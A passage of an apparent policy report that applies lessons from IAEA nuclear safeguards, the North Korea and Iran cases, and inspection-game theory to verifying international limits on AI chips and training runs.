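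The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is about three SQs, but less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. NVIDIA gave no starting date and, as Voltgrid News notes, did not say what would happen to customers who refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it leaves out the older H100s. Honest companies will probably cooperate, and one reseller told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. But the tool does nothing about chips that have already disappeared.

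The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make such checks a legal requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This could be a feature of the chip or its software, such as timed replies, or it could be periodic on-site audits or inventories. Commerce would choose, so the Act might lead to more visits and no change to the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced.

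Companies would also have to report whenever the mechanism could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there were signs of tampering. They would have a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before having to report. As under INFCIRC/153, a report would not require proof of diversion.

Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could take two more before requiring any. Those four years are longer than an accelerator stays useful, which is about three years. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and end user of every advanced chip exported. This may be the bill's most valuable provision for a future agreement, because the records would give inspectors a list of chips that the inspected state had not written.

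The chip industry opposes the bill. In March, its American trade association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible.

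The Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters want it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and in November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a group of chip-export bills that committee members wanted in the package, but it did not list them. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that China had already denounced the plan to add export controls to the defence bill. Nuclear safeguards depend on a state's agreement to be inspected, whereas the Act would have to work against the wishes of the government it mainly concerns.

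### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Inspectors could search more thoroughly under an agreement that both governments consented to. Baker and colleagues separate verifying declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, and they divide the search into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for all the work done in known data centres, and establish that nobody is running hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Power meters and network taps help with the first task, because inspectors know where to install them. For the second, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from factory to data centre and building servers that will not run outside the rules. They would supplement these measures with satellite images, suppliers' records, financial audits and inspections of suspicious sites.

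Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies could help find both undeclared nuclear material and untracked chips. If 300 people knew about a hidden data centre and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. But Iraq's enrichment programme stayed secret for years even though several thousand people worked on it, which suggests this calculation is unreliable. A government chooses whom it hires for such work and can threaten their families, so the chances are not independent and are far below 1%.

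Electricity use is a better clue for chips than for most enrichment plants. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 32,150 of them need about 45 megawatts. A centrifuge plant that could make one SQ of highly enriched uranium a year might need only about a hundred kilowatts. But Tarmiya also needed a lot of power, and nobody inferred from this that it was an enrichment plant. A state could put its chips beside an aluminium smelter, which uses hundreds of megawatts, or divide them among ten ordinary-looking buildings. Electricity use also becomes a weaker clue as algorithms improve. In the worked example, the same performance would take only 5 megawatts after two years of progress.

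Inspectors could count chips as they are made. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces nearly all the leading AI processors designed outside China, and three companies supply most of the stacked memory that goes into them. A verifier could add up their output, subtract the chips that owners had scrapped, and compare the result with what states declared. The number scrapped would be the least certain figure. If 10 million chips had been made and the number scrapped were uncertain by just 1% of that total, 100,000 chips could be in secret use, or about three SQs. Requiring owners to hand in dead chips for destruction would remove most of that uncertainty.

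Old stock is harder to account for. The IAEA faced a comparable task in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly building nuclear weapons. Inspectors compared years of enrichment records with the uranium on hand, and by 1993 they had found no sign that any was missing. The government cooperated, and inspectors could check the plant's output against known physics. For chips, they would have invoices and electricity bills, which are easier to forge. Chips also leave no residue that inspectors could collect with a cotton swab, as they do with nuclear material. An emptied data hall still has its cooling pipes and thick power cables, but these show only that computers once stood there.

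Manufacturers' records also have gaps. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese firm Sophgo after a processor it had made for Sophgo turned up in an accelerator from Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. Huawei can now have its accelerators made in China by the chipmaker SMIC, and these would not appear in TSMC's or NVIDIA's sales figures. Inspectors would have to count them as they left the factory, and China would have to allow this. If China's factories produced the equivalent of 500,000 H100s a year and the counting began three years late, inspectors would have only China's word for 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 47 SQs.

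## What followed when nuclear inspectors raised the alarm

Inspectors who discover hidden chips or missing plutonium can't recover them. They can only tell governments, which then have to agree on a response and carry it out before the cheating state gets what it wants. The IAEA has raised alarms over North Korea and Iran. In both cases governments had years to respond, far longer than a training run takes, but North Korea still built a bomb.

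### Timely detection and timely warning

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, argued in the 1970s that inspectors have to discover a government's approach to a bomb early enough for other governments to do something about it. This standard, known as timely warning, is stricter than timely detection. It requires that:

detection time + response time < time the state needs

The IAEA's timeliness goals cover only the time taken to detect a loss, not the time needed to respond. If a state needs ten days to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts, other governments would have only ten days to act even if inspectors noticed the loss immediately. Cochran argues that this is too short even for the agency's staff to write a report and its Board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

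Wohlstetter worried more about what states could accumulate within the rules than about diversion. A country could separate plutonium for its power stations, declare every gram, and decide later whether to build a bomb. He estimated that turning the stored plutonium oxide into metal would take no more than a week in a workshop costing about $1.4 million. In 1946, American planners had hoped for two to three years' warning because they mistakenly believed that engineers could make plutonium unfit for weapons. Wohlstetter wanted to keep separated plutonium out of countries without nuclear weapons altogether.

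A large declared stock of AI chips poses the same problem. A state with a million H100s could complete the run of 10^26 operations in about three days. Other governments would be very unlikely to stop it in time, even if inspectors noticed within an hour.

Wohlstetter also complained that governments ignore warnings. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 after accepting Canadian and American help for peaceful purposes. The explosion could be detected without inspectors, but in his account the US State Department responded mainly by making excuses for India.

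### From an anomaly to the Security Council

An alarm often begins with something small, such as a broken seal or a sample that does not match the state's records. Inspectors ask the state for an explanation and measure again. If they are still not satisfied, the IAEA's Director General can request a special inspection and inform the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board can call on the state to take any step essential and urgent for verification. It can also declare that the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material.

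If the Board finds a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires it to call for a remedy and report the matter to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can cut off technical help, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the state's rights as a member. Only the Security Council can oblige all countries to impose sanctions. That takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

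The procedure has no fixed timetable. The draft of the Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran already said that the matter raised questions for the Security Council, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA's Board of Governors Finds Iran Isn't Complying with Nuclear Obligations*. The Board adopted the finding of noncompliance on 12 June but took almost 15 months to vote to report Iran to the Council.

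### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and within months laboratories found that this account was wrong. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions between 1989 and 1991, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

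American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold hidden waste, which might have settled the question. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, less than a year after the first inspection, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect.

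In spring 1994 the operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that could have revealed the reactor's operating history. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities (SQs). That October North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement postponed the inspection of the waste sites.

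The freeze lasted eight years. The reactor could make roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, so the agreement kept North Korea from making perhaps 48 kg, or six SQs. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. In December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and the Board reported it to the Security Council a second time in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Broad UN sanctions followed five days later.

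Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months of arriving, but this was up to three years after the country had separated the plutonium. In 2002 they raised the alarm immediately, well within the three-month goal for irradiated fuel. Other governments then had almost four years before the nuclear test. That was probably enough warning by Wohlstetter's standard, but the governments did not agree on a response that worked.

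### Iran's growing stockpile

Inspectors established in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years, and the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and closer monitoring. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

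In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new plants. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026). Crisis Group quotes IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warning that the agency was becoming less confident it could maintain continuity of knowledge.

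Inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium. The agency estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten SQs. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced such material. The inspectors did what safeguards require for this declared stock and found no diversion, while Iran openly accumulated the kind of stock that worried Wohlstetter.

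Inspectors took much longer to find evidence of Iran's past activities. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect come from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful. The Board has complained about Iran's cooperation since 2019, about 16 years after the suspected programme ended. The concerns had been unresolved for more than six years when the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

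On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency.

### Where Iran stands in December 2026

Diplomats have twice come close to restoring inspections. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran terminated the agreement in November after another critical Board resolution. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The 60-day period for negotiating a nuclear deal ran out in August, according to the Arms Control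 Association's *Country Resources*.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because either country could veto sanctions. Grossi still appealed to the Council for access on 27 October.

Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). On 29 November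 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation repeated that inspections must wait until the agency condemns the attacks (Rahman, 2026, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

An Iranian spokesman told state television that the alleged non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks help to explain why inspectors lost access, but they cannot explain the original finding, which the Board adopted the day before the bombing and which concerned Iran's conduct since 2019.

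The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such highly enriched uranium, so inspectors have missed about 17 in a row. The agency's estimated conversion time for this material is one to three weeks. Iran would probably need much longer, because the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the 60% material is intact. Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of it, but not whether anyone has moved it.

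The dates of the three alarms show how long each step took:

| | North Korea | Iran, first referral | Iran, second referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' concerns emerge | 1992 | 2003 | 2019 |
| Board finds non-compliance | April 1993 | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Board reports to the Security Council | April 1993 | February 2006 | September 2026 |
| UN sanctions | October 2006 | December 2006 | Old sanctions restored in September 2025 |

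Even in the fastest case, more than three years passed between the inspectors' concerns and the first sanctions.

### The states that gave no cause for alarm

Defenders of safeguards can point to the far larger number of countries where nothing went wrong. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The other 15 had an outdated type of agreement meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. The Board has found only six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Neighbours that might otherwise suspect each other can read the agency's conclusions every year, which is useful even if none of them planned to cheat.

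The record does not show that safeguards deterred any country. Around 1960 a well-known American study warned that ten more countries might have nuclear weapons within five years. Only France, China and India tested a device between then and the mid-1970s, even though comprehensive safeguards did not exist until 1972. Wohlstetter attributed this restraint to alliances, security guarantees and the cost and risk of a weapons programme. In the 1970s South Korea, under American pressure, gave up plans to buy a reprocessing plant before it had any plutonium to divert. Safeguards may have been the deciding factor in some countries, but a government that considered cheating and decided against it would have little reason to say so.

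A favourable conclusion also covers only one year. The IAEA judged that the declared material of Iran and other states had remained in peaceful activities in 2024. For 2025, the agency could draw no conclusion about the uranium it had been unable to verify, as the Board noted in a resolution of 10 June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

### Responding to an alarm about chips

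The Security Council could do little to enforce an agreement between the United States and China, because each could veto any measure against itself. The two governments would need responses that do not depend on a Council vote. Either could respond to a violation by resuming the forbidden training, but that would end the agreement rather than enforce it.

Cutting off the supply of chips affects only future purchases. A state that already has 100,000 H100s could finish the run in the worked example in 29 days, before a missed delivery made any difference. A cutoff would hurt more over a longer period, as the state's chips became obsolete, and would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips. The United States already restricts sales to China, so it has less left to withhold unless it first relaxes those restrictions as part of the agreement.

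Economic sanctions are slow mainly because governments have to agree on them after the alarm. The 2015 agreement with Iran partly solved this. If a party to it complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not stop them from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back within about a month. Inspectors still did not get into the bombed sites, so a quick penalty does not necessarily make a government cooperate.

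With operating licences, a chip would have to keep renewing an expiring permit to run. After an alarm, the issuer would stop granting permits, and chips with working locks would stop running when their current ones expired. Renewals would also help with detection, because a chip that sends no renewal request is either switched off or running without its lock.

Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent, since uranium remains just as usable when inspections lapse. Expiring licences deny use as well as detect misuse.

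The licence period has to be short. A state with 96,500 H100s could finish the 10^26-operation run within one 30-day licence period, just as it could between 30-day inspections. With a million chips, it could complete about a third of the run on even a one-day licence. The decision to stop renewing would also have to be almost automatic. The licences would be useless if officials kept renewing them while they debated the evidence for 15 months, which is how long the Board debated over Iran.

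A government would hesitate to accept chip licences that expire automatically, because a rival could use an unrelated quarrel as a pretext to block renewal and shut down its data centres. But the licences would not restrain a government that could issue them for its own chips. One compromise would be to guarantee renewal as long as inspectors confirm that they have had the access the agreement promises. Under that rule, Iran's refusal of access would have been enough to stop its chips, regardless of who was to blame for the war. States that feared an attack might reject the rule for that reason.

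All of this depends on the licence check being hard to bypass. A state that could bypass it could ignore the expiry date, and a state planning to cheat would probably develop a way to do so first.

### When a state expels the inspectors and keeps its chips

North Korea acted openly in December 2002. The American National Academies excluded this kind of open diversion from an analysis of undeclared weapons, reasoning that it would itself provide timely warning. A government that sent chip inspectors home would give the same warning. Detection would be certain and immediate, so other governments would have as much time to respond as the state needed to finish.

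After the state expelled the inspectors, none would be there to see evidence of tampering, so only tamper resistance would still matter. Suppose every chip has a working licence lock, and the state has 100 workbenches that can each unlock one chip a day. Unlocking 32,150 chips would take almost 11 months. But if algorithms improved at the rate assumed earlier, the number of chips required would fall in the meantime. After about six months the state would have 18,500 unlocked chips, enough to complete an equivalent run in another 90 days. Other governments would have about nine months in total before the run finished. If the state had found a reusable key before it expelled the inspectors, it could start training the day they left.

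Other governments might consider force. Data centres are in some ways easier targets than a uranium stockpile, which can be stored in a tunnel indefinitely. A state could move the 32,150 H100s in a few dozen lorries, since they would fill about 4,020 servers of roughly 130 kg each, but it would then need to find 45 megawatts of power and cooling to run them. But attacking a nuclear-armed state would risk a far greater disaster than most training runs would.

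An agreement could allow more time by limiting each state's chips, much as Wohlstetter wanted to limit stocks of plutonium. The limit would have to be about 7,900 unlocked H100s to ensure that the run took at least a year after an expulsion. Smugglers alone are thought to have brought more than 50 times that many advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. For the largest AI powers, the length of the warning would therefore depend almost entirely on how long the locks held.

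## When the risk of detection deters a state that prizes computing power

A state that expels inspectors reveals its intentions, but one that would rather cheat in secret must weigh what it could gain against the likelihood and consequences of being caught. Safeguards are meant to make compliance the better choice. The IAEA does not quantify deterrence, but game theorists have calculated how likely detection must be to deter cheating. The answer depends on how much the state wants what the agreement forbids and how much it would lose if caught, neither of which inspectors can measure.

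### The break-even probability

Suppose a state that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if inspectors catch it, both compared with what it would have had by complying. If p is the detection probability, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + L)

The IAEA's three verification levels would then deter these gains:

| Detection probability | Largest gain it deters |
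|---|---|
| 90% | 9 times the loss |
| 50% | The loss itself |
| 20% | A quarter of the loss |

Deterrence rises steeply as detection approaches certainty. In the earlier example, inspectors who checked 717 chips out of 10 million had a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of 32,150. If they checked about twice as many, they would have a 99% chance, enough to deter a state that would gain up to 99 times as much from success as it would lose if caught.

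That assumes tampering leaves traces. Earlier, a 30% chance that the state had an undetectable attack capped the inspectors' overall detection probability at 70%. But that cap reflects the inspectors' uncertainty about the attack, and the state knows more than they do. If the state has tried such an attack on its own chips and trusts it, it sees almost no risk of detection, and no sample of chips, however large, will deter it. A state without such an attack faces the full 90% chance of detection.

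False alarms also weaken deterrence if governments punish states for them, because a state that might be punished for a violation it didn't commit has less to lose by committing one. If the chance of detection, p, is 50% and a compliant state runs a 10% risk of wrongful punishment, inspections deter only violations whose gain is less than 0.8 times the loss from punishment. Without that risk, they would deter any violation whose gain is less than the full loss.

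### When the cheater keeps the gains

The basic condition assumes that a state loses everything it gained once inspectors catch it. That is plausible for plutonium still in a workshop, but much less so for a trained model, which the state can copy before anyone arrives. If a caught state keeps a share k of its gain, cheating doesn't pay when

G / L < p / (1 − p + kp)

| Share of the gain kept | Largest gain deterred at 90% | At 50% | At 20% |
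|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times the loss | 1 | 0.25 |
| A quarter | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Half | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| All | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Letting a state keep what it gained by cheating weakens deterrence most when the probability of detection is high. At 90%, a state that keeps everything needs only a tenth of the gain to make cheating worthwhile that it would need if it lost everything when caught. Even if inspectors are certain to find a violation, finding it after the state has finished deters no gain larger than the loss from being caught. Inspectors would often do better to detect violations earlier than to increase the probability of detection.

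*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) accounts for the delay before detection. In its model, the state gains a fixed amount for each month its violation lasts and incurs a fixed penalty once inspectors discover it, which they always do by the end of the year. The state complies if the penalty exceeds the gains it expects before discovery.

They apply this to stores of used reactor fuel, where inspectors can visit at the end of any of the first three quarters and make a full check at the end of the year. Suppose the inspectors can make only one visit before the full check. If they always come at midyear, a state that starts in January, or just after the visit, has six months before it is detected. If they pick the date at random, with a probability of one third for the first date, one half for the second and one sixth for the third, the state can expect no more than five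 and a half months, whenever it starts. The penalty then has to outweigh five and a half months of gains. If the visit has only a 50% chance of revealing the violation, the figure rises to eight months.

Using a forbidden model fits this pattern, since each day of use benefits the state further. A training run is different because much of its value comes at the end. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models violations of that kind with a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect cheating if the agreement is to serve its purpose. For a 90-day run, the critical time is less than 90 days, and probably much less if a partly trained model is already useful.

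### Why both sides act at random

Calculations like these belong to a branch of game theory called inspection games. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the branch to the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn, who studied the monitoring of Soviet-American arms control in the early 1960s.

In the simplest case, one state faces one inspector, who can make one visit that would reveal any cheating. If the inspector were sure to come, the state would comply and the visit would be wasted. If the inspector stayed away for that reason, the state would cheat, and the inspector would regret not visiting. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, so in equilibrium both act at random.

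The inspector visits with probability G/(G + L), where G is the state's gain from undetected cheating and L is its loss if caught. This makes cheating and complying equally attractive to the state. The state cheats just often enough that the expected savings from a visit equal its cost. If a visit costs $1 million and catching a violation saves $100 million, the state cheats 1% of the time. A heavier penalty lets the inspector visit less often but does not reduce the rate of cheating.

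In Dresher's game, as described in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the state can count them. Suppose the inspector has one visit in three months, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of 25%, in the second with 25% and in the third with 50%. The state can still expect half the gain from cheating undetected, because it can cheat safely once the visit is over. Inspectors of AI chips should therefore avoid a fixed annual quota of visits that the state can see them use up.

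### What an announcement changes

In 1966 another game theorist, Michael Maschler, analyzed a version of the game in which the inspector first announces the probability of a visit and commits to it. In the one-visit case with equal gain and loss, the inspector could announce a 51% chance of a visit. The state would then lose on average by cheating, so it would comply all the time instead of 99% of the time.

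The commitment to inspect has to be binding. An inspector who is sure that the state will comply has every reason to skip the visit and save its cost, and if the state expects that, it will cheat. Maschler imagined a roulette wheel that would decide whether each visit took place, with a probability both sides could check. For chips, the two governments could each contribute a secret random number, and the two numbers together would determine the site and date. The governments would publish the odds, but the operator would not know the date in advance.

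In Dresher's three-month example, Maschler's rule leads the state to comply until the inspector has used the visit, and then to cheat. If a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, the announcement lowers the expected damage from 0.8 to 0.5 of the damage from an undetected violation, according to von Stengel's formulas.

Avenhaus and Krieger explain that inspectors are well placed to move first because they can publish a policy and stick to it, while a state can hardly announce that it intends to cheat. Announcing a policy would make no difference in a zero-sum game, but inspection isn't zero-sum, since false alarms hurt both inspectors and states. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, an announced procedure leads the state to comply even when false alarms are possible.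 This is encouraging for chips, because the current sensor described earlier would produce many false alarms across a large fleet.

In many of the models that Avenhaus and Krieger study, the best timetable for visits is also the same whether or not the visits deter the state, so inspectors can choose dates without knowing G and L. They need those values only to judge whether the timetable is enough to deter the state.

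### The covert adversary

Cryptographers also came to study deterrence, through their work on protocols that let parties who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Protocols that stayed secure however the parties misbehaved were too slow for most uses. Faster protocols were secure only if every party followed the instructions and did no more than try to learn secrets from the messages it received.

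In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats. Their protocol exposes any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, which they call the deterrence factor. In its simplest version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other party opens one at random to check it and uses the other copy. Someone who has doctored one copy has a 50% chance of exposure. If there are ten copies and the other party opens nine, the chance is 90%. Inspectors who take apart a random sample of chips and leave the rest running use the same principle.

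In 2023, Shavit applied the idea to AI by assuming a chip owner who breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. The draft design for network taps described earlier also builds on this idea. A covert state fails the first time one of its attacks on a monitoring system is exposed, so it can't attack as often as it likes, as an openly hostile state can. If each attempt carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, 20 attempts carry a 64% risk of at least one exposure.

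Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The state wants to go on looking compliant.
2. Inspection is likely to expose any violation large enough to matter.
3. Exposure would cost the state more than the chance of success is worth.
4. The state therefore complies, even if it is able to break its chips.

If the first three steps hold, chip security doesn't need to be perfect. However, Aumann and Lindell's proof concerns only the second step. Their protocol catches cheating at the stated rate whatever the cheaters' motives, but they say that some cheaters will accept the risk and that an attempt may succeed completely. The chip owner in Shavit's model is more cautious than these cheaters, because it won't cheat unless it expects to keep appearing compliant.

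The second step is also weaker for hardware than for cryptography. Aumann and Lindell require that the protocol accuse a party only if it cheated, a standard that no seal or power probe can meet. A state can rehearse its attack at home on copies of the monitoring equipment and wait to use it until it works reliably. Its 20 attempts would then not each carry an independent 5% risk of detection, and it might need only one.

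### A state that expects a decisive lead

A government that thinks a secret training run would put it permanently ahead has a very large G. If it values that lead at 20 times the loss from exposure, inspectors need a detection probability above 95% to deter it. At 100 times, they need just over 99%.

The loss may also shrink as the gain grows, because a state with a decisive lead might be able to ignore sanctions or dictate terms to those who impose them. If L falls to zero, only certain detection can deter the state, and only if the alarm comes before the model is finished. Such a state would have little reason to join an agreement. Daley (2026) makes this point in *Proving the Negative* about a leader that expects its advantage to last, and assumes in the rest of his analysis that neither side expects a lasting advantage.

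Both G and L depend on how much a state values compliance, and it values compliance less when it suspects its rival of cheating. Suppose a successful violation would leave a state 4 units better off than complying, while exposure would leave it 6 units worse off. Inspectors then need a 40% chance of detecting a violation to deter it. If the state comes to suspect that its rival is cheating, compliance might be worth 2 units less. The state would then gain 6 units from a successful violation and lose only 4 if exposed, so the required chance of detection rises to 60%. Credible inspections of the rival therefore reduce a state's temptation to cheat.

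The design of the agreement also affects the size of the lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares chips that enforce the rules themselves with chips that only let others verify compliance. It concludes that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the original danger, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead, even though either side could stop complying overnight. The other side could presumably resume its own training just as quickly, whereas under enforced limits, a state that had secretly broken the limits on its chips would race against a rival whose chips were still restricted. This reasoning depends on the rival noticing the defection soon, which makes early detection more important.

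### A state that can deny responsibility

A state that can blame a mismatch in its chips' records on faulty memory or a software bug has less to fear from an alarm. If inspectors detect 90% of violations, but other governments accept the state's excuse half the time, its risk of being held responsible is 45%. That risk deters a violation only if the state's gain from getting away with it is at most 0.8 times its loss from being held responsible, compared with nine times if the risk were 90%.

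Denial is even easier when several parties could be responsible, such as a ministry, a cloud company and a foreign customer who share a data centre. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender who sees an attack but is unsure who made it, and wants to punish only the guilty. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who then have more reason to attack. A notorious smuggling network could therefore give a government cover to divert chips itself.

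In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi offer a remedy for cryptographic protocols, which is to give the victim a proof of cheating that also convinces outsiders. They argue that even a small chance of detection should then be enough, because public humiliation or legal consequences deter more than private discovery. In the terms used here, a larger L allows a smaller p.

Outsiders could check some evidence about chips for themselves. If one chip had signed two contradictory records for the same hour, anyone with the chip's public key could confirm both signatures. The state might still say that a thief had copied the key, but it would have to explain why it had not reported the theft. A scratched enclosure is much weaker evidence, since outsiders have to trust the inspector's account of how it was scratched.

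The rules can also make it harder for a state to pass off deliberate interference as ordinary faults. The draft on network taps suggests that the two sides test the system together to learn which faults occur on their own, agree on a tolerable rate, and set the steps of an investigation in advance. If 100 faults a month were normal, a state could probably cause five more without being noticed, but not 100 more.

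### A state that doubts anyone would punish it

North Korea and Iran both had reason to think that exposure would bring a slow and divided response. If a cheater keeps its gain unless it is punished, the risk that deters it is p × r, where p is the probability of detection and r is the probability that governments act on a detection. If inspectors detect 90% of violations and governments act on 20% of detections, the risk of punishment is 18%. That deters about as much as an 18% detection rate would if governments always acted.

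Work on AI verification often omits r, the probability that detection leads to a response. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that its analysis ends with detection and does not specify what response would deter violations. Governments would strengthen deterrence far more by raising r from 20% to 80% than inspectors would by raising p, the probability of detection, from 90% to 99%.

The way governments vote affects r. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies the same break-even condition to a coalition of four states that decides by majority whether to retaliate. Averaged over 13 sets of assumptions about how members would vote, the chance of retaliation is about 92%, which deters an attack unless its benefit is more than about 11.5 times its cost. The average excludes a case where members vote almost at random, and the paper is about coalitions with weapons as powerful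 as nuclear warheads, so 92% is a generous estimate for sanctions over computer chips.

A simpler calculation shows what a veto does. Suppose each of four governments independently has an 80% chance of supporting a response to a real violation and a 20% chance of supporting one to a false alarm:

| Votes needed | Response to a real violation | Response to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four | 82% | 2.7% |
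| All four | 41% | 0.2% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates mistaken punishment, but it also halves the chance of justified punishment. Even with perfect detection, the largest gain that the coalition can deter a state from pursuing falls from 4.5 times the loss to 0.7 times.

A state that breaks a useful agreement may lose the agreement itself, including the limits on its rival, even if no one votes to punish it. If it values those limits, the prospect of losing them can deter it even when it expects no sanctions.

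### How much verification is enough

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between two countries in which this loss of cooperation provides much of the deterrence. A country that secretly pushes ahead needs 12 months to complete its breakout. To make the attempt a losing choice, monitoring needs only a 32% chance of detecting it within those 12 months, which corresponds to one finding every 31 months on average.

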